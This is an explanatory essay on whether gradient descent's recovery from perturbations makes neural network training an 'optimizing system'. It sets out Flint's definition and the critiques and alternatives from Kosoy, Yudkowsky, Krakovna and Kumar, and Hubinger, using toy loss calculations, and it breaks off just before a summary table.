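# Does Gradient Descent's Recovery from Perturbation Show That Training Is an Optimizing System?

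## Gradient descent, perturbations and the question they raise

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes all of them a little at a time to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error. If training is disturbed partway through, for instance by adding random noise to the parameters, the loss usually jumps and then comes back down as training continues.

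Theorists who study what it means for a system to optimize disagree about what this recovery shows. On one view, it is what makes training an optimizing system. On another, it shows almost nothing, because a process that keeps moving downhill will end up somewhere low wherever it starts. On a third, recovery counts only if training returns to the same solution after large, targeted perturbations.

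### Going downhill

Write θ for the whole list of parameters and L(θ) for the loss. In the usual set-up, which Cho (2025) lays out in the lecture note *Machine Learning*, the loss is an average: score the network's error on each training example, add up the scores and divide by the number of examples. The data stay fixed, so L depends on θ alone, and one can picture it as a landscape with a height for every parameter setting. The gradient ∇L(θ) collects the slopes, one for each parameter, and points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent steps the other way:

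θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The arrow means "replace the old value with the new one", and η is a small positive number, the step size or learning rate.

A toy network with a single parameter θ illustrates the rule. The network multiplies its input by θ twice, so an input x gives the output θ²x. We train it on one example, with input 1 and correct output 2, using the squared error, so the loss is L(θ) = (θ² − 2)². This curve has two valleys, with bottoms at θ = √2 (about 1.414) and θ = −√2, where the loss is zero, and a hill of height 4 between them at θ = 0. Its slope is 4θ(θ² − 2). If we start from θ = 1 with η = 0.001, the slope is −4, so the first step moves θ to 1.004 and the loss falls from 1 to about 0.984. Further steps move θ toward √2, where the slope is zero.

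Any setting where the gradient is zero is a stationary point, and the update rule leaves it unchanged. The toy loss has three stationary points. Two are the valley floors, which are local minima because no small change lowers the loss, and the third is the hilltop. With two or more parameters there are also saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives a test based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues measure curvature. A stationary point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, a local maximum if all are negative, and a saddle point if some are positive and some are negative. In high dimensions at least one eigenvalue is likely to be negative, which makes saddle points more common than local minima.

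Computing the exact gradient takes a pass through all the training data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random batch B of examples at each step instead:

θ ← θ − η∇L_B(θ)

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, presents mini-batch gradient descent as a compromise between using one example at a time, which takes little computation, and using them all, which is more stable. A mini-batch gradient points only roughly downhill. It is usually not zero even at a minimum of the full loss, so the parameters keep jittering there, and the jitter can knock them out of a shallow valley.

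That jitter is part of the training procedure, whereas a perturbation is a change that someone imposes from outside while the procedure runs. The simplest kind is random noise added to all the weights (the parameters that scale signals between neurons). A structured perturbation targets something specific. For example, an experimenter might delete chosen weights or corrupt the data during the first part of training. Changing the weights only moves the network to another point on the landscape, but corrupting the data changes L itself for as long as the corruption lasts.

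Suppose the toy network has settled at θ = √2 and someone overwrites θ with 1. The loss jumps from 0 to 1, and descent brings θ back to √2. Overwriting θ with −1 also raises the loss to 1, but descent then takes θ to −√2. The loss is symmetric about θ = 0, so the two runs have the same loss at every step, and someone who watched only the loss could not tell them apart.

### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

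The dispute centres on a definition from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations (the target configuration set) from any starting point in a larger set (the basin of attraction), and that still tends towards the same small set if it is perturbed on the way. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because nudging one of them changes the arrangement in which they come to rest, and they don't tend towards any small set of arrangements. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A system is more robust if it can be pushed in more directions, and harder, without changing where it tends to go.

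One of Flint's examples is a computer running gradient descent, where the system is the whole physical machine. Its basin of attraction contains every state in which a working computer is running the algorithm, and its target set contains the states in which the memory cells for the current estimate hold the location of the optimum. Flint also describes a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on the same loss as the toy network's, with a step size of 0.001, and points out that computer code rarely keeps working correctly when a variable is overwritten as it runs. The essay gives that program a single target, √2. Strictly there are two, since overwriting the estimate with a negative number sends it to −√2, but the definition allows a perturbation to send a system to a different member of its target set.

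Flint's main gradient descent example assumes a convex loss with a single lowest point. Neural network losses have many minima, so applying Flint's definition of an optimizing system to training requires choosing a target set. The set could contain every minimum with low loss, only the region around one of them, or every parameter setting that makes the network compute a certain function.

With small enough steps and a reasonably well-behaved loss function, gradient descent from almost any starting point settles at a low loss. Changing the weights mid-training gives it a new starting point. If every descent on a fixed loss function ends at a low loss, what does recovery show? *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, notes that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system and lists "Attractors as boring optimization" among the difficult cases.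 In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is roughly what Flint calls a target configuration set.

### What "it recovered" can mean

In the weakest sense, recovery means that the loss came back down. It can also mean that the run ended in the same loss basin, a region of low loss whose points can be joined by straight lines without the loss rising. A third meaning is that the network computes the same function, so it gives the same outputs as before even on inputs unlike the training data, though its weights may differ. Testing for the last two requires a reference network. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copy a partly trained network, perturb one copy, train both on identical batches and compare the results.

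The loss can recover even if the parameter or the function does not, as the toy network shows. After the overwrite with −1, the parameter settles at −√2, across the hill from its old value of √2. The function still recovers along with the loss, because θ² is 2 in either valley and the output is 2x for every input. If the network's output is instead θ² + θ(x − 1), the second term vanishes on the training input, x = 1, so the loss curve is unchanged. After the same overwrite, the loss recovers as before, but the function changes. On the input 3, the network gives about 4.83 at √2 and about −0.83 at −√2.

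In real networks the first kind of case arises through symmetry. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameter list but not the function. A hidden layer of d neurons has d! orderings (3,628,800 for ten neurons), so every local minimum has at least d! equivalents that behave identically (the proof is an exercise in *Dive into Deep Learning*). Yet Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024) note in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that the straight line between two reordered versions of one trained network tends to cross a region of high loss, so two networks can compute the same function and lie in different loss basins.

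### The loss barrier

To decide whether two trained networks share a loss basin, researchers blend their weights and see how far the loss rises along the way. For networks with parameters θ and θ′, the loss barrier is

sup over α of [ L(αθ + (1−α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1−α)L(θ′) ]

where α runs from 0 to 1 and "sup" means, in effect, the largest value. The first term is the loss of the blended network. The other two subtract what the loss would be if it changed evenly from one endpoint to the other. Suppose θ has a loss of 0.10 and θ′ a loss of 0.30, and the blends give these figures:

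| α (share of θ) | Loss of the blend | Evenly interpolated loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

If these five points include the peak, the barrier is 1.00 and the networks lie in different loss basins. A barrier near zero would mean they lie in the same basin. For the toy network's two solutions, the barrier is 4, the height of the hill at θ = 0.

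The measure goes back to *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020), which used classification error instead of loss and checked 30 evenly spaced blends. That version subtracts the average of the two endpoints, so it agrees with the formula above only when the endpoints are equally good. If the loss in the example climbed steadily from 0.10 to 0.30, the formula above would give zero and the averaging version 0.10. Frankle and colleagues treated anything under 2% as no barrier, to allow for noise. According to *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026), the barrier is still the standard measure, and the worst blend usually lies near the midpoint.

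Two networks with zero barrier between them do not necessarily compute exactly the same function. Kwok and colleagues found that such networks still differed somewhat in their internal representations, probably because they can handle individual examples differently. The barrier is based on average loss over a dataset, which can hide those differences.

### Two kinds of basin

The word "basin" has now appeared in two senses. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a given process ends at a given target. A loss basin is a region of the landscape where the loss is low, and one can map it without running any training. For the toy loss, with very small steps, the basin of attraction of √2 contains every positive number, including θ = 10, where the loss is 9,604. The loss basin around √2 is far smaller. If "low" means a loss under 0.1, it runs only from about 1.30 to 1.52.

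Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, complain that the literature uses even the narrower word "basin" loosely, for any area of fairly low loss. They formally define a basin as a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The loss stays close to its average inside the set and is clearly higher just outside it. They require straight lines because earlier work had found curved low-loss paths between any pair of solutions. If curves counted, nearly all trained networks would share one basin, and the term would not distinguish between them.

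A basin of attraction depends on the process as well as on the landscape. On the toy network's fixed landscape, a run that starts at θ = 16 with η = 0.0001 descends to √2. With η = 0.001, the first step from the same point overshoots across the hill to −0.256, and the run ends at −√2. A run from θ = 22 with this larger η overshoots twice and comes back to √2. From starting points beyond about 22.4, the overshoots grow without limit.

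Physicists have measured this effect in systems of particles, where energy takes the place of loss. Asenjo, Stevenson and colleagues (2013), in *Visualizing Basins of Attraction for Different Minimization Algorithms*, ran several algorithms on a system of three interacting atoms with four stable arrangements, using 170,607 starting positions. They compared each end point with that of steepest descent, which is gradient descent with very small steps. BFGS, which estimates curvature to speed up the search, reached a different minimum than steepest descent for 23.45% of the starts. FIRE, which builds up momentum as it moves downhill, did so for 3.68% with a small maximum step and over 11% with a larger one. The mismatch grows with the size of the system. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, found that in packings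 of more than about 64 soft disks, FIRE and a memory-saving variant of BFGS almost never reached the same minimum as steepest descent.

So a perturbed run can leave its loss basin without leaving the basin of attraction in Flint's sense. The toy network that goes from √2 to −√2 stays within the basin of attraction throughout if the target set is every low-loss minimum, but the perturbation pushes it out if the target is √2 alone.

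## The view that recovery is what optimization consists in

People who hold that recovery makes training an optimizing system start from an observation about software. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint observes that if someone uses a debugger to overwrite a variable in a running program, then for most programs either the variable no longer matters and nothing happens, or the program crashes or gives a wrong answer. A web server that loses a central variable halfway through answering a request, for example, will probably fail.

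If a program is adding the numbers from 1 to 10 and someone resets its running total to zero after the first five, the program finishes with 40 instead of 55. Each later step adds to the damaged total without repairing it.

The program that finds √2 by gradient descent does recover when its current estimate is overwritten. The overwriting has a real effect, because the program computes its next step from the new value. Every later estimate differs from what it would have been, and the run may take more or fewer steps. But if the new value is positive, the estimate heads back toward √2, and with enough time the program gives the answer it would have given anyway.

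Flint finds the same pattern in physical systems, especially ones that contain living things. Suppose a team of builders lives on a sealed construction site with a blueprint and all the materials. If someone knocks down a few walls overnight, the builders put them up again the next day, and the finished house still matches the blueprint. Similarly, a dog moved a few inches in its sleep still finds its water bowl when it wakes. Flint thinks this recovery distinguishes optimizing systems from other systems. Most physical systems, like the billiard balls, don't tend to recover. A satellite given a small push, for example, stays in its new orbit.

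### From the square root to neural networks

Rohin Shah extended the argument to landscapes with many minima in his summary of the essay for the *Alignment Newsletter* (2020), taking the target set of gradient descent to be all the local minima of the loss. If someone changes the parameters θ while the program runs, it will "probably still work". Shah calls this "quite impressive" because most programs would fail. Changing almost any other variable would probably break this program too.

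On Shah's reading, a run has recovered completely even if it ends in a different loss basin from the one it was heading for, as the toy network does when it moves from √2 to −√2. A run that gets stuck in a local minimum with high loss has also reached the target. Anyone who wants recovery to mean that the network works well again has to restrict the target set to minima with low loss.

The view applies to the training process, not the network it produces. According to Flint, a system that identifies faces by running images through a neural network is an AI system but not an optimizing system. If someone changes a weight in a finished network, the weight stays changed unless further training moves it back.

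### The ball and the robot

A ball rolling in a valley also meets Flint's definition. It ends up at the bottom wherever in the valley it starts, even if someone pushes it on the way down. Flint accepts this result. The definition does not require a mind, an intention, or one part of the system that optimizes another. A growing tree qualifies too, because it keeps growing toward full size after losing a branch, although its branches will end up arranged differently.

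The ball lacks strength, which for Flint depends on how many dimensions of a system one can disturb, and how far, while it still recovers. The ball recovers from changes to its position and velocity, but not from a change of shape, since a cube would not roll, or from a wall across the slope, which would stop it.

If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over a wall built across the slope. The target is the same, but the system now withstands many more kinds of interference, so Flint counts it as a stronger case of optimization. A continuous series of systems runs from the ball alone to the ball with a capable robot, with no point at which optimization suddenly begins.

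If the systems in this series are ranked by the kinds of disturbance they can handle, training under plain gradient descent is much closer to the ball alone than to the robot. Overwriting a weight is always the same kind of disturbance, much like pushing the ball to another point in the valley. The robot can deal with a change in the valley itself, but a ridge across the path of plain gradient descent would turn it aside or trap it. Counting dimensions instead would rank training very high, because a network with a million weights has a million separate numbers that someone could overwrite.

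Flint's definition rules some things out, such as a bottle cap. The researcher Daniel Filan had pointed out that some definitions of optimization would absurdly count the cap as an optimizer because it keeps water molecules inside the bottle. Flint excludes it because the water only stays where it already was. If someone takes a molecule out, the cap does nothing to bring it back.

### What gradient descent cannot survive

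The robot also makes the system more fragile in one respect. A microscopic change is unlikely to stop a ball from reaching the bottom of a valley, but flipping a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it. Flint uses "duality" for the extent to which a system can be divided into a part that does the optimizing and a part that it optimizes. Highly dual systems tend to tolerate changes to the part being optimized but break when the optimizing part changes.

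In gradient descent on a computer, for example, the current estimate is the part being optimized, and the code that computes slopes and updates the estimate does the optimizing. The program still descends after the estimate is overwritten, but changing one sign in the update rule makes it climb. The toy run that starts at θ = 1 would then go to the hilltop at θ = 0.

A tree has no such weak point, because every cell carries its own copy of the DNA and damage to a few copies matters little. A tree cut at the base can even sprout a new trunk. Flint knew of no artificial system that could recover from comparable damage. Flint treats the whole computer as the system, which makes training look less robust than the overwriting experiment suggests, because the harmless changes are confined to the memory cells that hold the parameters.

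### Why not just say that training lowers the loss?

On a simpler definition, a system optimizes if it moves toward states that rank higher on some scale. Training would qualify because the loss falls. Flint objects that every system would qualify, since for anything that happens one can invent a scale on which it counts as an improvement. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), a paper on what it takes to be an agent, makes the same point with a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° and can therefore be described as having that goal.

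Perturbation can test a claim that a process has a particular target. Suppose a bug replaces every gradient in a training run with a random direction. Someone could call wherever the weights end up the target, but that description fails the test, because nudging the weights partway through a repeat of the run makes them end up somewhere else. A working run passes if the target is low loss, because the loss comes back down after the nudge.

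The definition requires a small target set because any system would pass the test if the target were broad enough. A rock in a box, for example, stays within the set of all its possible positions however often someone moves it.

Shah had argued earlier that a definition of optimization needs to account for generalization, meaning how a system behaves outside the situation in which it was observed. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah credits Flint's definition with doing this through robustness. The definition depends on claims about what would have happened under other conditions, but Shah still considers it significantly better than any previous attempt.

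### Yudkowsky's alternative: how improbable is the result?

An older proposal puts the emphasis on the outcome. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky starts with a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. The next step is to find the share p of outcomes that are at least as good as the one that occurred. The optimization power, in bits, is

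log₂(1/p)

Each extra bit means that the result lies in a target half the size. A one-in-a-million outcome scores about 19.9 bits.

For the toy network, suppose that the possible outcomes are all values of θ between −3 and 3, all equally likely, and that a lower loss is better. Both valleys count toward the share.

| Loss reached | Share of values at least as good | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
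| 1 | 24.4% | 2.0 bits |
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 3.7 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.75% | 7.1 bits |

These scores don't depend on whether anyone disturbed the run. A run that reaches a loss of 0.001 gets 7.1 bits whether it goes smoothly or someone knocks it off course three times on the way. A program that solves θ² = 2 by algebra, with no running estimate to disturb, would score at least as well. Flint's test separates these cases, because only a system that returns after a disturbance passes it.

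A variant by Alex Altair, a researcher in the same field, does measure recovery. Altair's *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023) subtracts the earlier state's score from the later state's. If the toy run has reached a loss of 0.001 and someone overwrites θ with 1, the score falls by about 5 bits. Descending to 0.001 again raises it by the same amount, so recovery counts as optimization in the same way as the original descent.

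Both versions depend on what one considers likely beforehand. If θ could have been anywhere between −30 and 30, every score in the table would rise by about 3.3 bits, even though the training run would be the same. Altair illustrates the problem with probes that land on a foggy planet and roll together into clusters, which is surprising until one learns that the planet is covered in craters. Similarly, a low final loss is very improbable for randomly chosen weights, but not for weights trained by gradient descent.

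Yudkowsky instead uses perturbation to help decide when it is useful to describe something as an optimizer. There is no point in saying that a coin that always lands heads wants to land heads. The description becomes useful when we can disturb a system enough to lose track of its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. Training fits this fairly well. An engineer who adds noise to a large network's weights cannot work out by hand which values the weights will pass through as training continues, but can be fairly confident that the loss will fall again.

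A more recent statement gives less support to the claim that training is an optimizer. *Optimization* (2026), a LessWrong wiki page that Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, compares a ball on a complicated mountain with the chess program Stockfish. Following the local slope until the ball gets stuck in a pit predicts its path better than assuming it will steer around pits to reach the bottom. With Stockfish, it is easier to predict that it will win than to predict its next move. The page concludes that Stockfish is more of an optimizer than the ball. Plain gradient descent resembles the ball in that each step depends only on the slope at the current point, so it cannot steer away from a bad minimum further on.

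The two approaches can rate the same training run differently. A large network that reaches a low loss can score very high on Yudkowsky's measure, since almost no random setting of its weights would do as well. The same run would be a weak case under Flint's test if it could recover only from changes to the weights.

### Making robustness precise

Flint describes robustness in words. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar turned it into a formal definition in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead and that change at each step according to fixed rules. Krakovna and Kumar place a pattern p in a surrounding context c, which is the state of the rest of the board, and let the rules run. The pattern is robust for a property P within a set of contexts C if

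for every c in C, the run that starts from p placed in c eventually reaches a state in P.

Their counterpart to the ball in the valley is the eater, a stationary pattern that absorbs gliders. Gliders are small patterns that travel across the board. From many starting arrangements of approaching gliders, the board ends up empty except for the eater. An eater that moved around looking for patterns to absorb would correspond to the ball with the robot. A glider corresponds to the satellite, because it does not return to its old path if a collision redirects it.

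A pattern looks more like an optimizer as C gets larger and P gets smaller. For training, p would be the training program, C the weight settings it might have to continue from, and P the results that count as success. Krakovna and Kumar build all disturbances into the starting state, for example as a glider that will hit the pattern later, whereas Flint imagines someone intervening from outside. This difference matters little for plain gradient descent on a fixed loss, since overwritten weights are a new starting point.

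In the formal version, relaxing the target can increase robustness. Training can succeed from an enormous range of weight settings if P contains every local minimum, but C has to shrink if P contains only one loss basin. Deciding which combination is the stronger case of optimization requires a way to measure the size of both sets, and Krakovna and Kumar had not found a clearly correct one. They also had to withdraw the empty board as an example of an optimizing system. They had included it because small groups of live cells placed on it die out, but then saw that every finite pattern would qualify for the same reason.

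Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, measured recovery directly in Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life in which cells can take any value from 0 to 1. Some Lenia patterns, known as creatures, keep their shape as they travel. The team blocked the information from a small patch of the grid, repeated this for every active cell of four creatures, and recorded whether each creature's shape returned to its normal range. Recovery depended on the creature and the patch's location. Blocking a patch at most places along the front of one creature destroyed it. Blocking a patch never destroyed a second creature, although in some places it turned the creature into a different pattern or made it grow out of control.

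Some of the creatures that regained their shape set off in a new direction. Cool and colleagues still count this as recovery, because they define a creature's target as its shape, whatever its position or direction. Shah makes the same kind of choice about gradient descent by allowing a run to finish at a different minimum. The Lenia experiment also shows that two systems can both recover from some disturbances but differ greatly in which ones they survive, a detail that a bare report of recovery leaves out.

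### What the view commits its holders to

This view implies that simple systems optimize. Altair accepts this, treating optimization as a weaker notion than agency, one that "includes balls rolling into basins". On the Dovetail wiki, Altair's *Defining optimization* also counts attractors as optimizers, but treats agents, which are "trying" to bring about the changes they make, as the more interesting cases. A December 2025 post, *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, also treats convergence to an attractor as characteristic of optimization, and considers how an agent can produce it in one part of the world without lowering total entropy.

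For neural networks, the view implies that a return to any low-loss point is real but weak evidence of optimization. The run has corrected a disturbance that would have ruined most programs, but the disturbance affected only the weights, and the target included every good minimum. The evidence would be stronger if the run recovered from larger changes or from other kinds of interference, such as corrupted data, or if it returned to a smaller target. Loss that stayed high after a disturbance would count against robustness to disturbances of that kind and size.

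Experiments are needed to determine how robust training is in this sense. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project includes this question in a proposed research programme on training dynamics, which would investigate what attractors training has and how perturbations steer a run toward or away from them.

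## The view that recovery comes too cheaply to count

Critics of Flint's definition can accept every experiment in which training recovers and still deny that the recovery means much. Some think recovery follows from the definition of a basin of attraction. Others point out that metal bars and one-line programs recover just as well. Still others hold that optimization depends on what a system computes, which can't be determined from its recovery.

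### Does the perturbation clause add anything?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a review of Flint's *The ground of optimization* that the words "despite perturbations" in his definition are redundant. The definition already requires the system to reach the target from anywhere in the basin of attraction, and a perturbation that leaves the system inside the basin only gives it another starting point there. Without those words, Kosoy says, the definition is the ordinary concept of an attractor.

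The argument takes only a few lines to write out. Let F be the rule that turns the system's current state into its next one, T the target set and B the basin, so that

if x is in B, then applying F to x again and again leads to T.

Suppose someone changes the state from x to y partway through. From then on the system applies F to y, and by the definition of B it ends in T exactly when y is in B. With very small steps, the toy network's basin for √2 contains every positive number, so anyone who knew this could have predicted, without trying it, that θ would still converge to √2 after being overwritten with 1.

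This reasoning requires x to be the complete state, meaning everything that affects the next step. The weights alone are often not enough, because engineers usually lower the learning rate during training. Suppose the toy run starts at θ = 1 and takes 2,000 steps with η = 0.001, then 2,000 more with η = 0.000001. It reaches √2 well before the switch. If someone resets θ to 1 at step 500, it returns to √2. If they reset it just after step 2,000, the remaining steps move θ only to about 1.008, and the loss ends near 0.97.

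Kosoy's argument still holds if the state includes the step count. The setting θ = 1 is then inside the basin at step 0 and outside it at step 2,000. But an experimenter who varied only the initial weights would not have discovered this.

The argument also assumes that the pushes stop. If someone resets θ to 1 after every step, θ never gets past 1.004, although any one of these resets would be harmless by itself. Small pushes can add up as well. With η = 0.001, the largest correction that descent makes anywhere between 0 and √2 is about 0.0044 per step. Suppose the run has settled at √2 and someone then subtracts a fixed amount after every step:

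| Amount subtracted each time | Where θ settles | Loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.414 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1.347 | 0.034 |
| 0.005 | −1.66 | 0.57 |

Descent would easily correct a single push of 0.005, but the same push repeated at every step is stronger than any correction and drags θ across the hill. Whether a system withstands continuing disturbance therefore depends on the strength of its corrections as well as the size of its basin. Flint's definition doesn't specify whether the perturbations stop, so on one reading the clause does add a requirement.

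Corrupting the training data is a different kind of perturbation because it changes the loss, and therefore the rule F. If the experimenter later restores the clean data, the corrupted stretch amounts to one large push to the weights, and recovery depends on whether they are still in the basin of the clean process. If the data stay corrupted, training has become a different process with its own basins, and where it leads can't be read directly from the old ones.

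One can rescue the redundancy argument by treating the data, the code and even the experimenter as parts of one closed system. Krakovna and Kumar do something similar in the Game of Life when they build every disturbance into the starting state. Nothing then comes from outside, so Kosoy is right by definition. But nobody knows in advance where the basin of such a system ends. An undisturbed training run shows only that the states along its own path lie in the basin. Disturbing the run can test other states, so the clause still usefully describes an experiment, even where it adds nothing to the logic.

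### Metal bars and empty boards

If someone heats one end of a metal bar and leaves it alone, its temperature evens out. If they then hold a flame to the middle, it evens out again. One reader of Flint's essay offered the bar as a difficult case because it has a clear target, the states of uniform temperature, and reaches that target from any distribution of heat that does not vaporize it.

The bar resembles training more closely than one might expect, because heat flow is itself a form of gradient descent. Divide an insulated bar into three segments with temperatures u₁, u₂ and u₃, and measure its unevenness by

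E = ½(u₁ − u₂)² + ½(u₂ − u₃)²

A gradient descent step on E changes the temperatures as follows:

u₁ ← u₁ + η(u₂ − u₁)

u₂ ← u₂ + η(u₁ − 2u₂ + u₃)

u₃ ← u₃ + η(u₂ − u₃)

This is also the standard rule for simulating heat flow along a bar, where each segment gains or loses heat in proportion to the temperature difference from its neighbours. With η = 0.25, a bar with three segments at 90, 30 and 30 degrees moves to 75, 45 and 30 after one step and eventually settles at 50 throughout. If the middle segment is then heated by 30 degrees, the bar settles at 60. The unevenness has returned to zero, just as the loss does in training, but the bar has not returned to its old temperature. Whether it has recovered therefore depends on whether the target is any uniform temperature or 50 degrees specifically.

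More examples are easy to find if the target can be chosen freely. Flint's satellite does not return to its old orbit after a push. But if the target is wreckage on the Earth's surface, a satellite in low orbit counts as an optimizing system, because drag slowly brings it down from almost any such orbit. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked whether adding a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy would create a system that optimizes for a bigger black hole. Flint agreed that it would, and compared it to the ball rolling downhill.

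Recovery was just as easy for the empty board that Krakovna and Kumar withdrew from their Game of Life examples. A live cell with fewer than two live neighbours dies, so a stray cell added to an empty board dies at the next step. A stray cell placed well away from any other finite pattern dies in the same way, so counting the empty board as an optimizing system would have meant counting every finite pattern.

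Another participant in the discussion was willing to count them all, provided that one separates systems that don't affect each other. If two planets 20 light-years away are about to collide, they will do so whatever people on Earth do. The universe as a whole therefore tends robustly toward the collision, but people contribute nothing to it. Similarly, a distant pattern on the board contributes nothing to the death of a stray cell.

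A square block of four live cells in Conway's Game of Life contributes to its own repair. If someone removes one cell, it reappears at the next step because the empty position has exactly three live neighbours, which is the number that produces a new cell. Adding a cell next to the block, however, can destroy it. Gradient descent also contributes to recovery by this standard, because if someone overwrites the weights and switches off the updates, the loss stays where the disturbance left it.

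### How small is the target?

Flint's requirement of a small target set is the main defence against cheap examples. One natural way to compare the target with the basin of attraction is to calculate

log₂(size of basin / size of target)

The rock in a box gets zero bits because its target and its basin are the same set. Flint uses the same reasoning to exclude the universe as a whole. The universe tends toward maximum disorder, but almost all of its possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder, so the target fills nearly the whole basin. Flint says the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system.

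The metal bar shows why the answer depends on how one counts states. Only a tiny minority of the possible temperature patterns along the bar are uniform, but the overwhelming majority of the ways to arrange the energy among its atoms make the temperature nearly uniform.

The difference is easy to calculate for a box of 100 gas molecules. Each molecule is in the left or the right half, and the target is a roughly even spread, with 40 to 60 molecules on the left.

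| What counts as one state | Share of states in the target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The number of molecules on the left | 21 of 101, or 20.8% | 2.3 bits |
| The side that each individual molecule is on | 96.5% | 0.05 bits |

The gas behaves in the same way under both descriptions, yet one gives it a modest score and the other almost none.

Physics gives a more general reason to expect this. According to *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, the microscopic laws are reversible, so two different starting states of a closed system can never turn into the same final state. One sees many states converge on a few only by grouping states together or looking at just part of the system. In a training run, that part is usually the memory that holds the weights. The weights can converge from many starting points because the computer releases heat into its surroundings.

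Some trivial examples pass the size test. A program that sets a variable to zero at every step recovers from any overwriting in one step. If the variable has 64 bits, 2⁶⁴ possible values lead to one target, which gives a score of 64 bits. Enlarging the variable to 128 bits doubles the score, although setting it to zero is no harder than before.

The same trick can inflate any other system's score. Suppose a coarse grid divides the toy network's basin into 1,000 values of θ, 10 of which are in the target. The score is log₂(100), about 6.6 bits. Now suppose the program also has ten dummy variables, each with 1,000 possible values, and resets them all to zero at every step. The basin becomes 10³⁰ times as large and the target stays the same size, so the score rises to about 106 bits, even though the descent on θ hasn't changed.

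Real networks can have dummy variables of this kind. If a weight never affects the output, its gradient is zero and plain gradient descent doesn't change it. But many training runs also use weight decay, which moves every weight slightly toward zero at each step, including the useless ones. A network with thousands of such weights would then look like a more powerful optimizing system than the same network without them.

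Measuring sets by counting their points is also a problem when the sets are infinite. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* gives the example of a square-root algorithm that starts from any positive number and ends in a small neighbourhood of the root. The two sets are the same size by this measure. The formula 1.41 + 0.01x/(1 + x), for instance, pairs every positive number x with its own number between 1.41 and 1.42. Yet the algorithm seems to have done some optimizing.

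Measuring lengths instead of counting points avoids this result, but the score then depends on which variable describes the network. If the toy network's basin is θ between 0 and 10 and its target is θ between 1.40 and 1.43, the target is 0.3% of the basin, which gives 8.4 bits. If we describe the network by θ², the number by which it multiplies its input, the same target is about 0.085% of the basin and the score is 10.2 bits. The choice is harder for a large network, because many weight settings can compute the same function, and one could count either the settings or the functions.

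One suggested remedy is to require the simplest set of states that describes the system. This would remove dummy variables, but observers might still disagree about which description is simplest.

For neural networks, the size objection is weaker than these examples suggest. A random setting of a large network's weights almost never has low loss, so low loss is a small target by most reasonable ways of counting. A more serious worry is that training may have several small targets at once. With weight decay, the average size of the weights may settle at a value and return to it after a disturbance. By Flint's test, this value would then be a target of training, just as low loss is, and the test gives no way to tell which of them training is for.

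### Evidence of the wrong kind

A program that finds a minimum by algebra fails Flint's test only because it has no running estimate to disturb, yet most people would say it optimizes. It might use an iterative routine for part of the algebra, such as calculating a square root. That routine could recover from a disturbance, but it would be solving a smaller problem with a different objective.

Cases like this are a reason to look at how a system works instead of where it ends up. Ngo supported this approach partly because of a problem with measuring disturbances. Switching off an AI system is a tiny physical change, but it ends the optimization completely. We can call it a large disturbance only if we already know which parts of the system are doing the optimizing. Ngo preferred to define optimization by the computation a system carries out, and proposed as a first attempt that an agent is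 an optimizer if it plans toward a goal using abstractions.

Plain gradient descent fails this test because it responds only to the slope at the current point. Ngo noted that the proposal also excludes evolution, so it probably needs broadening. A version broad enough to include evolution, which improves organisms without planning, would probably include gradient descent too.

Kosoy proposes agency as an alternative, and describes it as optimization plus learning. An agent can steer any world in a class of possible worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Kosoy thinks a theory of AI risk needs to distinguish agency from optimization because it would otherwise have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which also tend robustly toward certain outcomes but require very different solutions.

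By Kosoy's standard, gradient descent is a borderline case. The same update rule can train a network to recognize images or to translate text, and it gets information about each loss function by computing slopes at each step. But in its plain form it stores nothing about the landscape except its current position, and it does not get better at descending. Overwriting a weight doesn't test any of this, because the loss function stays the same. Changing the data or the task partway through training would be a more relevant test.

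Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known definition based on internal workings in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They treat gradient descent as a clear case and call it the "base optimizer". It searches through possible parameter settings, and its objective is the loss.

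On Hubinger and colleagues' account, training is an optimizer by construction, whether or not it recovers. With η = 0.001, a toy run that starts at θ = 23 overshoots further at every step and never settles, yet it remains an optimizer because it is still searching for a low loss. The metal bar carries out the same arithmetic as gradient descent on the unevenness E and always succeeds, but it is not an optimizer on this account because nothing in the bar represents E.

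Applied to the examples so far, the four criteria give these results:

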